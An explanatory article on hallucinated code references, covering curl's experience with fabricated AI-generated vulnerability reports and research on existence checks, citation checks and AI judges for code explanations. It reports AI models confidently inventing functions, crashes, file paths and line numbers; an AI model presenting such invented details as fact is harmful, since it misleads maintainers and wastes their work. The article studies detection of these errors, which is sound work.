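The maintainers of curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet, have dealt with invented details for several years. From 2019 until early 2026, the project paid people who reported genuine security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first wrote about AI-generated reports in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (Stenberg, 2024). One report, from December 2023, described a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than a block of memory can hold. The report was well written and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the relevant code three times without finding the overflow, then asked the reporter where it was. After several more exchanges, he concluded that it did not exist.

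One of Stenberg's favourite examples is *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*, a report submitted in May 2025 by a user called evilginx (2025). It described a way to crash curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. It included attack code and instructions for examining the crash in a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting a program. The debugger was supposed to stop in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`.

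The details fit together well. ngtcp2 is a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so a function with that prefix sounds plausible. The report also gave the contents of part of the processor's memory as `0x4141414141414141`. Each 41 stands for the letter A, and the attack code sent a long string of As.

In his slides about the case, Stenberg lists the function, the debugger session, the crash and the memory contents as inventions. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), which covers Stenberg's talk, quotes him as saying that he "wasted far too much time" on the report. A text search could have quickly shown that the function's name was missing from curl, but because of the name's prefix, a careful maintainer would also have had to search the ngtcp2 library.

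The report does not show what the model had in its context, so the model may have invented the function despite having some of the real code there. Stenberg wrote in 2024 that people were giving curl code to models and passing on the output.

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) wrote in July that about 20 per cent of that year's submissions to curl were what he called AI slop, and that only about 5 per cent had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total, and the team had received eight bad ones in the previous week. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still rules out rewards.

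#### What has changed since

By April 2026, Stenberg no longer considered slop a problem. He writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that almost every security report now involves AI but that most are very good. Maintainers were confirming about 15 to 16 per cent of them as vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than in 2024, and many of the others identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025.

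Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the end of the payments may also have discouraged people who sent in reports without checking them. Stenberg initially said, in early February, that ending the payments might not make much difference. The project also twice changed where it accepted reports in early 2026, which makes it harder to separate the causes. His figures count confirmed vulnerabilities, so they don't show how often reports still contain false names or line numbers.

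Accurate reports also take time to handle. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so its maintainers could rest, and Stenberg later wrote that the reports had been crowding out other work.

On 5 November 2026, curl received 45 reports of supposed vulnerabilities from OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to examine important open-source projects. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

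| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Stenberg considered the reports high in quality but much too quick to call a bug a vulnerability. Many of the errors were therefore misjudgements of real problems rather than invented functions. The completely wrong report recommended replacing curl's correct method with one that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

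## Checking that a cited file, line or name exists

The curl maintainers had to search the code themselves to find out that a reported function did not exist. Software can do this search with an existence check, which compares the files, lines and names in an explanation with those a parser finds in the source.

### The steps of an existence check

1. Get the source code at the version that the explanation describes.
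2. Parse each file and build a table of its length, the names it defines, what kind of thing each name refers to, and where each definition is.
3. Pick out the references in the explanation. Paths and line numbers have recognisable forms, and names often have code formatting, underscores or capital letters in the middle. Record which details belong together, such as a name and the line where the explanation places it.
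4. Look up each reference in the table and report the ones that fail.

The file orders.py has ten lines, and its table looks like this:

| Name | Kind | Where defined |
|---|---|---|
| `TAX` | constant | line 1 |
| `compute_total` | function | lines 5 to 10 |
| `orders` | input of `compute_total` | line 5 |
| `total` | variable | line 6 |
| `order` | loop variable | line 7 |

Step 4 consists of four tests. If a reference lacks a file, line or name, the software skips the test for it.

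```
for each reference in the explanation:
    if its file is not in the table:
        report a missing file, go to the next reference
    if its line is below 1 or past the end of the file:
        report a line out of range
    if its name is not in the table:
        report an unknown name
    if it gives a line for the name's definition,
    and the table does not have the name there:
        report a wrong position
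```

Many checkers leave out the last test, which matters for explanation A ("calculate_total, defined at line 7, adds the active prices and then tax").

| Explanation | Detail | Without the position test | With the position test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `calculate_total` | Unknown name | Unknown name |
| A | line 7 | Passes | Wrong position |
| B | `compute_total` | Passes | Passes |
| B | line 5 | Passes | Passes |

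Line 7 passes the range test because the file has ten lines. The position test is most helpful when the name is right and only the line is wrong. For "compute_total, defined at line 7", the software could find the name in the table and report that the correct line is 5. Explanation B passes every test because its mistake is about when the code applies the tax, which the table doesn't record.

The range test on its own catches few wrong line numbers. It would catch Code Llama's reference to lines 800 to 850 of a 664-line file. But if a model gave a line number in that file that was 50 too high, the test would notice only if the real line was among the last 50:

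50 / 664 ≈ 7.5%

Using the right version of the code matters too, since an edit can make a correct line number wrong.

In *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022) present DOCER, a checker designed to find names that programmers have removed from the code but left in the documentation. It compares the current code with the code as it was when the document was last updated, and flags any name in the document that appears only in the older version. In *Wait, wasn't that code here before?*, Tan, Wagner and Treude (2023) turned DOCER into a tool that scans a project's documentation whenever somebody proposes a change.

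DOCER would ignore `calculate_total` because that name was never in the code. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) ran DOCER on 612 files of instructions for coding agents. It extracted 29,454 possible names and found 18,048 of them in the code when each file first appeared. It left the other 39 per cent out of its results. Many of those were probably ordinary words, but any invented function names would also have been left out. A checker for AI explanations has to report names that were never in the code, so it has to deal with the false alarms that DOCER avoids.

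### False alarms

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) measures how often a missing path is a real mistake. Ghimire and Damian studied 3,602 instruction files, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how a project is organised. Programmers write most of these files, sometimes with an agent's help, so the error rates may differ from those in AI explanations, but the checking problem is the same. The software could not find 2,182 of the 41,090 paths in the files, or 5.3 per cent. Ghimire and Damian then reviewed a random sample of 180 of these missing paths.

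| Why the software did not find the path | Paths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The path was wrong | 76 | 42% |
| It was not a path in the project | 53 | 29% |
| It was a placeholder or an example | 20 | 11% |
| The software extracted it incorrectly | 18 | 10% |
| It was a generated or ignored file | 13 | 7% |

The check therefore had a precision of 42 per cent, which lowers the estimated share of wrong paths from 5.3 to 2.2 per cent. For 27 of the 76 wrong paths, the project had a file of the same name in another folder, which a checker could suggest as a correction.

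Names cause false alarms for other reasons. An explanation of orders.py might correctly say that Python's built-in `sum` function could replace the loop, but `sum` is not in the table. Adding the names from Python and the project's libraries would solve this. The table should leave out names from other languages, though, or an explanation that wrongly uses JavaScript's `length` could pass.

Paraphrases are harder to check. Entity tracing, the method Maharaj and colleagues used on summaries of Java code, starts with an existence check that could not match "prepared statement" to `PreparedStatement`. Ignoring capitals, spaces and underscores would fix this, but the checker would then also accept `ComputeTotal` for `compute_total`, though Python treats them as different names.

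Some programs also build names while running. If a program joins "compute_" to "refund" to name a function, `compute_refund` may exist in the running program without appearing anywhere in the source. Tan and colleagues found a similar problem with `text_out`. Programmers had removed the name from the source code, but the program still supported the feature.

Treude and Baltes inspected 50 of the names that DOCER flagged and judged 32 to be genuine errors, 12 false alarms and 6 unclear. In the false alarms, DOCER had mistaken common English words and other generic terms for code. When Tan and colleagues reported outdated names to 15 Google projects, four projects responded positively, four said the reports were false alarms, and seven had not replied by the time of writing. With this many false alarms, it's safer for a tool to show the reader an unknown name than to delete the sentence that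 contains it.

### Errors that pass the check

A wrong reference can pass an existence check when two files define the same name. Suppose `shop/orders.py` and `returns/orders.py` each define a `compute_total` function. An explanation could describe the function that calculates refunds but give the path of the one that calculates sales. The check would still pass, because the cited file exists and contains a function with that name.

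Some checkers make this more likely by looking for a name anywhere in the project. They would accept "compute_total in checkout.py" if checkout.py existed and some other file contained the function. Looking for the name in the cited file catches that error, but not the confusion between sales and refunds.

Shortened paths cause a similar problem. Ghimire and Damian accepted a path if it matched the end of a longer one, so "orders.py" would match either file in the example. They reviewed 100 of the paths that their software had found, and 99 were correct. That sounds nearly perfect, but the software found about 18 paths for every one it did not find. If 1 per cent of the 38,908 found paths were wrong, about 390 errors would have passed. With about 920 genuine errors among the missing paths, the recall would be:

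920 / (920 + 390) ≈ 70%

One error in a sample of 100 is too few to estimate recall reliably. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 93 per cent.

A checker that searches the text instead of parsing it can find a name in the wrong place, such as a comment. If orders.py had a comment saying "replaces calculate_total", a text search would accept the name in explanation A. A parser ignores comments, but it has to know the programming language. Tan and colleagues chose text search for DOCER because it works on any source file.

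It also helps to check what kind of thing a name refers to. Llama3-70B described `int16` as a Java data type. A lookup that only checks whether a name exists would accept `int16`, but a table that listed it as a method could reveal the mistake.

### Comments that code-hosting services reject

Services that host code run a limited existence check on review comments. GitHub records a line number and a side of the diff for each comment, and rejects the comment if the line is not valid. GitLab does much the same. Its bug report *Multiple flaws in "Discussions API / Create new merge request thread"* quotes an error message requiring "a valid line code".

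shy The, in *I Thought My AI Code Reviewer Was Finished*, describes an AI reviewer whose comments kept disappearing for this reason. In five test changes, 9 of its 14 comments had invalid positions and never appeared. The developer wrote a short program that reads the diff's headers and lists the lines that can take a comment. For the shipping example earlier, whose header contains `+42,9`, the list would run from 42 to 50.

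The developer later gave the model this list before it wrote its comments, and all 14 comments then appeared. This shows that the lines were in the diff, but not that they were the right ones. The list also includes line 48, where the earlier miscount put the return statement.

### Arafat's check on line references

In a December 2025 study, Arafat built a checker into a system for answering questions about code and tested it with 180 questions about 30 Python projects, including Flask, Django and PyTorch. Some questions came from templates such as "Where is X implemented?", and others from discussions on GitHub. Six small models, including versions of CodeLlama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Coder, answered every question, giving 1,080 responses.

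The system uses syntax trees to divide each project into functions, methods and classes, and records the line numbers of each piece. When it gets a question, it looks for pieces that share words with the question or resemble it in meaning. It also looks in files that the best matches import. The model receives up to about 12,000 characters of this code. It is instructed to cite only what it has been given, in a form such as [werkzeug/routing/map.py:498-512].

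The software then checks that each citation overlaps some of the retrieved code. Arafat describes this rule in words, but it can also be a formula. If the model cites lines a to b, and a retrieved piece of the same file covers lines c to d, the citation passes when:

max(a, c) ≤ min(b, d)

In one of Arafat's examples, the model cited lines 498 to 512 and the retrieved piece covered lines 492 to 664. The citation passes because the larger starting line, 498, comes before the smaller final line, 512.

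This is stricter than asking whether the lines exist, because it rejects real lines that the model was never shown. But it has several gaps:

- One shared line is enough. If the software retrieved lines 5 to 10 of orders.py, a citation of lines 10 to 400 would pass, although the file ends at line 10.
- A long piece can hide a large error. A citation of lines 548 to 562 is 50 lines away from the one in the example but still overlaps the same piece.
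- The rule doesn't check names. Explanation A would pass if it cited line 7 of orders.py.

The software could catch the first error by requiring the whole cited range to be inside the retrieved piece (c ≤ a and b ≤ d), but the other two errors would still pass the check.

#### What the 92 per cent measures

The paper's main result is "92% citation accuracy with zero hallucinations", but a response counts as accurate if it has at least one valid citation, so the figure doesn't mean that 92 per cent of the citations were right. A response with one valid citation and four invalid ones would count. Responses often had several citations, with an average of 5.2 in a separate test on Flask and the related library Werkzeug, although all 156 citations in that test passed.

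The models did not write all the valid citations themselves. If a model gave none, the software added the location of the piece that it had ranked highest. Arafat reports that 32 per cent of the responses with a valid citation needed this help, so the share of all responses in which the model supplied a valid citation was only about:

0.92 × 0.68 ≈ 63%

A citation that the software adds will always pass this check, because it comes from the retrieved code. However, roughly one in eight of these citations may point to irrelevant code, since the highest-ranked piece was relevant 87 per cent of the time.

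The claim of zero hallucinations seems to mean that every citation that passed the check really was in the retrieved code, which the check guarantees. The models themselves did hallucinate, as the paper's figures for each one show:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Responses with the model's own citation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 62% |
| Phi-3 mini | 15% | 68% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 12% | 74% |
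| Qwen Coder 7B | 7% | 79% |
| Llama 3 Groq 8B | 5% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 2% | 88% |

The flagged citations included files that did not exist, such as utils/helpers.py, and real files with line numbers that were 10 to 50 lines off, which Arafat attributes to outdated training data. Checking only that the lines existed would probably have missed most of these wrong line numbers, so it was worth checking citations against the retrieved code. But the overlap rule can only flag a wrong line that is outside the retrieved pieces, and the models may have made similar errors inside them.

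When models failed to give a valid citation, they had usually not followed the instructions. They left the citation out in 48 per cent of these cases and used the wrong format in another 28 per cent. They invented a location in 16 per cent and cited lines they had not been shown in the remaining 8 per cent. One of the badly formatted citations was "See map.py lines 492-664", which a person could easily follow but a checker that recognises only one format would treat as missing.

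Arafat also reviewed a sample of responses by hand and found that 31 of the 32 flagged ones contained genuine errors. The other was a false alarm, because its citation had just missed the retrieved code where the software had divided the file. Elsewhere the paper says there were no false alarms. Other figures are inconsistent too. For example, the text says the projects contained 69,280 pieces of code, but the numbers in its list of projects add up to 106,789. The percentages are therefore best treated as approximate.

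For comparison, Arafat asked ChatGPT the 30 questions about Flask and Werkzeug without giving it any code. In 14 responses, it cited files that did not exist or line ranges that were 50 to 200 lines off. That version of ChatGPT dates from November 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but it suggests how much the retrieved code helped.

Arafat acknowledges that a model can cite the right code and misinterpret it. If explanation B cited lines 5 to 10 of orders.py, the citation would pass the check and lead a reader to the correct function, but those lines would contradict B's claim about the tax.

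### DocAgent's existence ratio

An existence check can also produce a score for comparing systems. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025), in *DocAgent*, used one to evaluate a system that writes documentation for Python functions, methods and classes. GPT-4o listed the names that each description mentioned, with instructions to leave out Python's own names and those from common libraries. Software then looked for the remaining names in a table built from the project's syntax trees. The score, called the existence ratio, is:

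existence ratio = names found in the project / names mentioned in the documentation

The researchers tested DocAgent on nine projects created in 2025, after the release of the models it used. They compared it with two simpler methods. One gave a chat model only the code it had to describe, and the other had a model fill in the description from the surrounding code, as an autocomplete tool would.

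| Method | Model | Names mentioned | Existence ratio | Names not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocAgent | GPT-4o mini | 305 | 95.74% | 13 |
| DocAgent | CodeLlama 34B | 600 | 88.17% | 71 |
| Chat | GPT-4o mini | 347 | 61.10% | 135 |
| Chat | CodeLlama 34B | 488 | 68.03% | 156 |
| Autocomplete | CodeLlama 13B | 131 | 45.04% | 72 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. The paper has its own column of verified names, but it must contain a mistake, because it lists 366 verified names out of 347 mentioned. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of names, such as 212 out of 347, so they are probably right.

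The same model did much better with DocAgent than on its own, probably because DocAgent gave it more of the project to read. DocAgent documents a function before documenting the functions that call it, so the model has the first description available when it writes about the callers. In a test on 50 pieces of code, processing them in random order instead lowered the ratio from 94.64 to 86.75 per cent with GPT-4o mini and from 87.76 to 83.06 per cent with CodeLlama.

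The ratio measures only whether names exist, although Yang and colleagues present it as a measure of truthfulness. Explanation A would score 0, because its only name is wrong, and explanation B would score 1. A system can also improve its ratio by mentioning only names that are very likely to exist, even if the documentation becomes less useful. The score is therefore more informative alongside the number of names. With DocAgent, CodeLlama mentioned almost twice as many names as GPT-4o mini, and 529 of its names existed, compared with 292 of GPT-4o mini's.

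### What static analysis catches in generated code

Static analysis tools check that names exist, and also work out the types of values and whether each function receives suitable inputs. Their results on generated code show that some names are hard to check without running the program. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (April 2026) tested the Python tools Mypy and Pyright on code from six models, mostly older or small ones such as GPT-4 and Gemma 2 2B. Between 8.1 and 40 per cent of the models' responses used library features that did not exist. The tools detected 14 to 85 per cent of these, depending on the model and the set of programming tasks.

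Some of those detections were accidental, because a tool can flag a faulty program for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected about 200 hallucinations from each of three sets of tasks to see which the tools had flagged for the right reason. They also judged how many a better static tool could catch.

| Set of tasks | Flagged by either tool | Flagged for the right reason | Possible to catch |
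|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

Invented modules and imports were among the easier errors to detect, because the tool only has to look up a name in a list. Checking whether an object has a particular feature is harder when the object's type depends on earlier steps. In one of the paper's examples, averaging one column of a table gives one type of object and averaging two gives another, with some different features. Library descriptions can also be too vague. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list of options, but the tools accepted a list of pairs because the type information available to them didn't include this requirement.

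According to the researchers, static analysis could not have caught the rest. Some errors depended on the data the program would receive, and others came from unclear instructions or faulty tests.

Checking an explanation is easier in some ways, since many of its names belong to functions and files that a parser can list. But explanations also describe data. The code in orders.py shows that each order has a "price" and an "active" setting. If an explanation also included a "discount", a parser could show that the word is not in the file, but not whether the claim was false, because the orders come from elsewhere when the program runs.

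## Checking that what is said about the code is true

An existence check can't catch explanation B's mistake about the tax. That takes a support check, which compares the explanation's claims with what the code does. Support checks are harder to automate because the claims are in ordinary prose and could be about anything the code does. Researchers have had language models judge such claims, looked for statistical signs of hallucination, and turned claims into tests that software can run.

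### Entity tracing

Maharaj and colleagues check a summary of Java code one name at a time. Their method, entity tracing, has four steps:

1. A parser lists the names in the code.
2. A language model lists the names in the summary, and software removes any that the summary doesn't contain.
3. Software matches the two lists. If a name is not in the code, every sentence that uses it counts as an extrinsic hallucination.
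4. For each matched name, software collects the sentences that mention it. A language model reads them beside the code and labels the description correct, incorrect or irrelevant.

A summary fails if any description in it fails, and the output includes the name and sentences that caused the failure. The researchers tried having a model choose the sentences in step 4, but the model invented some of them, and a simple text search worked better. Adding examples of hallucinations to the judge's prompt made the results worse.

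They tested the method on their CodeSumEval dataset, in which about 32 per cent of the summaries contain an error. For comparison, they gave each judge the code and the whole summary and told it to list the names the summary described wrongly. The table shows F1 scores.

| Judge | Whole summary, asked directly | Whole summary, entity tracing | Single descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
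| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

These scores are macro-averaged, meaning that each is the average of the F1 for faulty summaries and the F1 for sound ones. On this dataset, a detector that flagged every summary would score 0.24, and one that flagged none would score 0.41. GPT-4o's score of 0.28 with the direct prompt is worse than flagging nothing, and suggests that it found fault with almost every summary. That prompt may have encouraged this by telling the model to list errors. The rise from 0.28 to 0.73 therefore exaggerates the benefit of entity tracing, although 0.73 is still well above 0.41.

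The results for single descriptions are weaker. GPT-4o scored 0.61, while flagging nothing would score 0.49. Its average precision and recall (0.59 and 0.69) imply that it caught a little under half of the wrong descriptions, and that only about one in five of the descriptions it flagged was wrong. It could still do better on whole summaries, because a faulty summary counts as correctly flagged even if the model flagged the wrong name in it. Entity tracing is therefore more useful for deciding which summaries to reread than for finding the error in them.

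The judges often accepted false descriptions when the code called a function whose definition they didn't have. They seem to have relied on the function's name, which is the same name bias that causes some false descriptions. The method also misses sentences that contain no name. If a summary introduced `compute_total` and continued, "It taxes everything first," the text search in step 4 would miss the second sentence.

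### Checking every sentence

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, deal with both of these problems. They split a summary into sentences, so that none goes unchecked, and they give the judge the definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the code uses. For each sentence, the judge looks for four kinds of error: a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong account of what the code does, and material that is irrelevant or that the code cannot confirm. The score is:

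score = 1 − errors found / (4 × number of sentences)

Explanation A is one sentence with a wrong name, and Explanation B is one sentence with a wrong account of the code. Each should score 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The total doesn't distinguish a wrong detail from a conceptual error, but the four separate answers do.

The researchers chose these four kinds of error after three annotators reviewed 300 summaries of Python and Java functions by Qwen-Coder, CodeLlama and GPT-4.

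| Kind of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Wrong account of what the code does | 35% |
| Irrelevant or unconfirmed material | 33% |
| Wrong type | 15% |
| Wrong name | 14% |
| Minor problems, such as repetition | 3% |

Only about one error in seven involved a name, and some of those were real names attached to the wrong thing. So even a perfect check that every name exists in the code would miss most of the errors in summaries like these.

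Bae and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings. The average correlation was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For the best earlier judge, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.41. Without the extra definitions, they were 0.40 and 0.44, so most of the improvement came from those definitions. Checking a summary with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge cost $0.004.

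The test summaries were partly artificial, because ChatGPT wrote them with instructions to include at least one false sentence. In its summary of a Python function that converts web addresses, ChatGPT named `urlparse` where the code calls `urlsplit`. It also wrote that the function returns a list of parts, when the function joins the parts back into an address.

### AI judges of review comments

A review comment is usually short and about a code change, so the judge can read the whole comment alongside the diff. *HalluJudge* tests this approach at the software company Atlassian. The judge scores each comment from 0 (the diff supports every claim) to 4 (the diff supports none) and explains the score.

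In one example, a programmer added a line that logs the length of a message header. The AI reviewer recommended calling `isPresent()` on the header, which only works if the header is an `Optional`, Java's wrapper for a value that may be missing. The judge detected the error because the new line calls `.length()` on the header. An `Optional` has no such method, so the header had to be ordinary text and the recommended code would not have compiled. A check that only confirms that a method exists could easily miss this error, because `isPresent()` is a real Java method.

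The researchers collected 143 comments that Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written about 97 changes. Human annotators judged 32 of them (22 per cent) to be ungrounded. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then judged the same comments using four prompts. The simplest, direct assessment, contained only the definition and the scoring scale. In the most elaborate, tree of thoughts, the judge had to look for evidence that the comment was grounded, then for evidence that it wasn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and weigh up the results. The other two prompts, which added examples or a list of steps, did no better than direct assessment and cost more.

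| Judge | Prompt | F1 | Approximate cost per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Tree of thoughts | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Direct | 0.82 | $0.009 |
| GPT-5.1 | Tree of thoughts | 0.76 | $0.011 |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 0.75 | $0.004 |

The paper's abstract gives an F1 of 0.85 and a cost of $0.009 together, but they come from different prompts. The direct prompt, which costs $0.009 per comment, scored 0.82. Atlassian's reviewer writes more than 40,000 comments a month, so checking them all with Gemini would cost about $360 with the direct prompt and $560 with tree of thoughts.

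It isn't clear what the 0.85 measures. The paper defines recall as the share of hallucinated comments that the judge catches, and also reports it as 0.85. But no number of catches out of 32 gives that figure, since 27 would be 0.84 and 28 would be 0.88. The researchers may have averaged the results for grounded and ungrounded comments, weighted by the number of each. In that case, a judge that passed every comment would have an F1 of about 0.68, so 0.85 would be less impressive than it looks.

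#### What developers thought of the comments

The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts with reactions from Atlassian's developers, who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 557 comments. The developers liked 370 of these, or 66 per cent. The share was only slightly higher among comments that a judge had passed as grounded, at 67 to 72 per cent, depending on the judge and prompt.

The judges also passed only 53 to 65 per cent of the comments that developers liked, so filtering with them would have hidden at least a third of those comments. With Gemini and tree of thoughts, developers liked about two thirds of the comments that the judge rejected, and a similar share of those it passed.

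Developers can like a comment out of politeness or dislike one that is true, so their reactions are only a rough guide to accuracy. The judge's definition of grounding is also strict: a comment is ungrounded if any of its claims relies on something outside the diff, so a correct warning that the change would break another file could fail the check.

#### Verdicts that depend on the wording

Rewording the question can also change an AI judge's verdict. In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini about `startsWithAny`, a Java method that tests whether a text starts with any item on a list. Its documentation wrongly said that the method ignored capitalization. The model usually answered no when asked whether there was an inconsistency, but it sometimes also answered no when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent.

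They then asked both questions about 142 Java methods, half of which had inaccurate documentation, with and without the surrounding code. None of the four versions had a precision above 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Requiring at least three of the four answers to agree on an error raised precision only to 0.61.

Hallu-Det, a detector presented at a software engineering conference in July 2026, changes the code instead of the question. It comes from the work mentioned earlier that separates explicit hallucinations from logical ones. Hallu-Det first checks the names in a summary, which catches many of the explicit errors. For doubtful cases, it uses versions of the code that look different but do the same thing. In orders.py, for example, `total += order["price"]` could become `total = total + order["price"]`. This change doesn't affect whether explanation B is true, so a verdict that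 differed between the two versions would be unreliable.

On summaries by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Hallu-Det had an F1 of 0.95, the best of the methods compared. How good that score is depends on the test data, because the dataset contains both original code and code that the researchers had altered to mislead the model. Of this model's summaries, 17 per cent were hallucinated for the original code and 97 per cent for the altered code. A detector that flagged every summary would have an F1 of 0.29 on the original code, 0.73 on an equal mixture and 0.98 on the altered code.

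### Statistical signals

A detector can also look for signs of hallucination without interpreting the claim. Liu and colleagues tested this on review comments and commit messages, the short notes programmers use to record changes. They fine-tuned three fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and the much smaller CCT5, and had each write comments on 264 changes and messages for 268 others.

The annotators found hallucinations in 43 to 47 per cent of the review comments and 14 to 22 per cent of the commit messages. They couldn't judge another 22 to 43 per cent of the review comments without knowing more about the project, so the true rate may be higher. CCT5, which invented `orderPathKey`, produced the comments most like human reviewers' comments, but it also hallucinated most often.

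The researchers calculated 26 signals for these texts, of four types:

- *Confidence* is how strongly a model favours the tokens in the text over the alternatives.
- *Attribution* is how much each part of the diff, or of the text so far, influences the next token.
- *Similarity* is how close the text is in meaning to the code.
- *Agreement with a reference* is how well the text matches what a programmer wrote about the same change.

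The last type is only available in tests, because a tool that already had a good comment wouldn't need to generate one. A tool can calculate the others without access to the internals of the model that wrote the text, by running the text through a second model.

#### How well the signals work

Each signal gives a text a score, and the researchers used ROC-AUC to measure whether hallucinated texts tend to score higher than sound ones. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated text scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one.

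Suppose two hallucinated comments score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2. These make four pairs of one hallucinated and one sound comment. The hallucinated comment scores higher in three of them and lower in the fourth, where it has 0.4 and the sound one has 0.6. The ROC-AUC is therefore 3/4, or 75 per cent. A perfect signal would have 100 per cent and a random one about 50 per cent.

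| Signals | Review comments | Commit messages |
|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 56.6% | 61.7% |
| Combination without references | 66% | 75% |
| Combination of all types | 69.1% | 75.3% |

The best single signals were only slightly better than chance. Combining them helped because different signals picked out different texts. However, the researchers fitted the combination to the same texts the annotators had labelled, so it may do worse on new ones.

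The paper also reports that the full combination classified 82.7 per cent of the review comments correctly. A detector that flagged every comment would do nearly as well, because about 81 per cent of the comments that the annotators had classed as either hallucinated or sound were hallucinated.

A model's confidence can mislead. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer added the value `false` to a function call. Qwen2.5's comment recommended passing `tlsClientConfig` to the function, although both the old and the new code already did so. The names in the comment had high confidence scores and were strongly influenced by the code, because the model had copied them correctly. The added `false`, which the comment should have been about, had very little influence on it. In the combined detector, high confidence from Llama 3.1 was a sign of hallucination, perhaps because that model tends to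 be overconfident.

Research on other kinds of text has had similar results. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested six sets of hallucination measures on the output of 37 language models. The measures often disagreed with human judgement, and using a language model, particularly GPT-4, as the judge worked best overall.

### Turning a claim into a test

Running the code gives evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, developed a method they call document testing. They first had three models write comments for 180 Java methods. At least half of StarCoder's comments, a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's were inaccurate. Nine existing ways of detecting errors, including asking GPT-3.5, showed no statistically significant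 relationship with the accuracy of GPT-3.5's comments.

In document testing, a model receives a method's comment and signature but not its code, so that the tests it writes reflect what the comment says. The model rewrites the comment as a list of statements in the form "WHEN this condition holds, THEN the method does that" and writes three tests for each statement. Software then runs the tests on the real code.

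According to one comment, a method for looking up values in a table returned `null`, Java's marker for a missing value, if it didn't recognise the column. The model wrote a test that looked up a column called "UnknownCol" and expected `null`, but the method threw an `UnknownKeyException`. A developer could see from the failed test which statement was wrong and what the code really did.

#### Weighing passes against failures

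A test can fail even when the comment is accurate, because the model may have written a bad test, so Kang and colleagues treat each result as evidence rather than proof. If a test passes with probability p when the comment is accurate and q when it isn't, each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p/q, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

To take made-up values, let p be 0.8 and q be 0.6. A pass then multiplies the odds by 1.33 and a failure halves them. After three passes and one failure, even odds become:

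1.33³ × 0.5 ≈ 1.19

This is a probability of about 54 per cent, so the one failure has nearly cancelled out the three passes. In the experiment, the method worked best when a failure counted for more than ten times as much as a pass. That makes sense because the annotators labelled a comment inaccurate if it contained even one false statement, and the true statements around it would still produce passing tests.

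On GPT-3.5's comments, the method's highest ROC-AUC was 0.67. One cutoff removed 46 per cent of the inaccurate comments, but also 28 per cent of the accurate ones. If a third of the comments were inaccurate, this cutoff would reduce that share to about 27 per cent.

Some tests failed for reasons unrelated to the comment's accuracy. One needed a data file that didn't exist. Another was based on a note that a method was "no longer supported", which the model took to mean that calling it would have no effect. The method still worked, so the test failed even though the comment was accurate.

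Invented references are also hard to test. One comment mentioned a method called `addOption` that the relevant classes didn't have, and Kang and colleagues left errors of this kind out of their main results. An existence check would easily find this error, so existence checks and tests work well together.

#### Checking the tests with a second program

Kiecker and colleagues reduced the number of false alarms by adding a second step. Their tool, CASCADE, also has a model write tests from the documentation and runs them on the real code. If any test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation alone, and the tool runs the same tests on that. These are examples for `startsWithAny`:

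| Test | Real code | New code | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HELLO World!" starts with "hell" | Fails | Passes | The documentation and the real code probably disagree |
| "Hello world!" doesn't match the list "h", "he", "world" | Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong |
| "Hello" doesn't start with "a" | Passes | Fails | The new code is probably wrong |

CASCADE reports an inconsistency if at least one test gives the first pattern and none gives the third.

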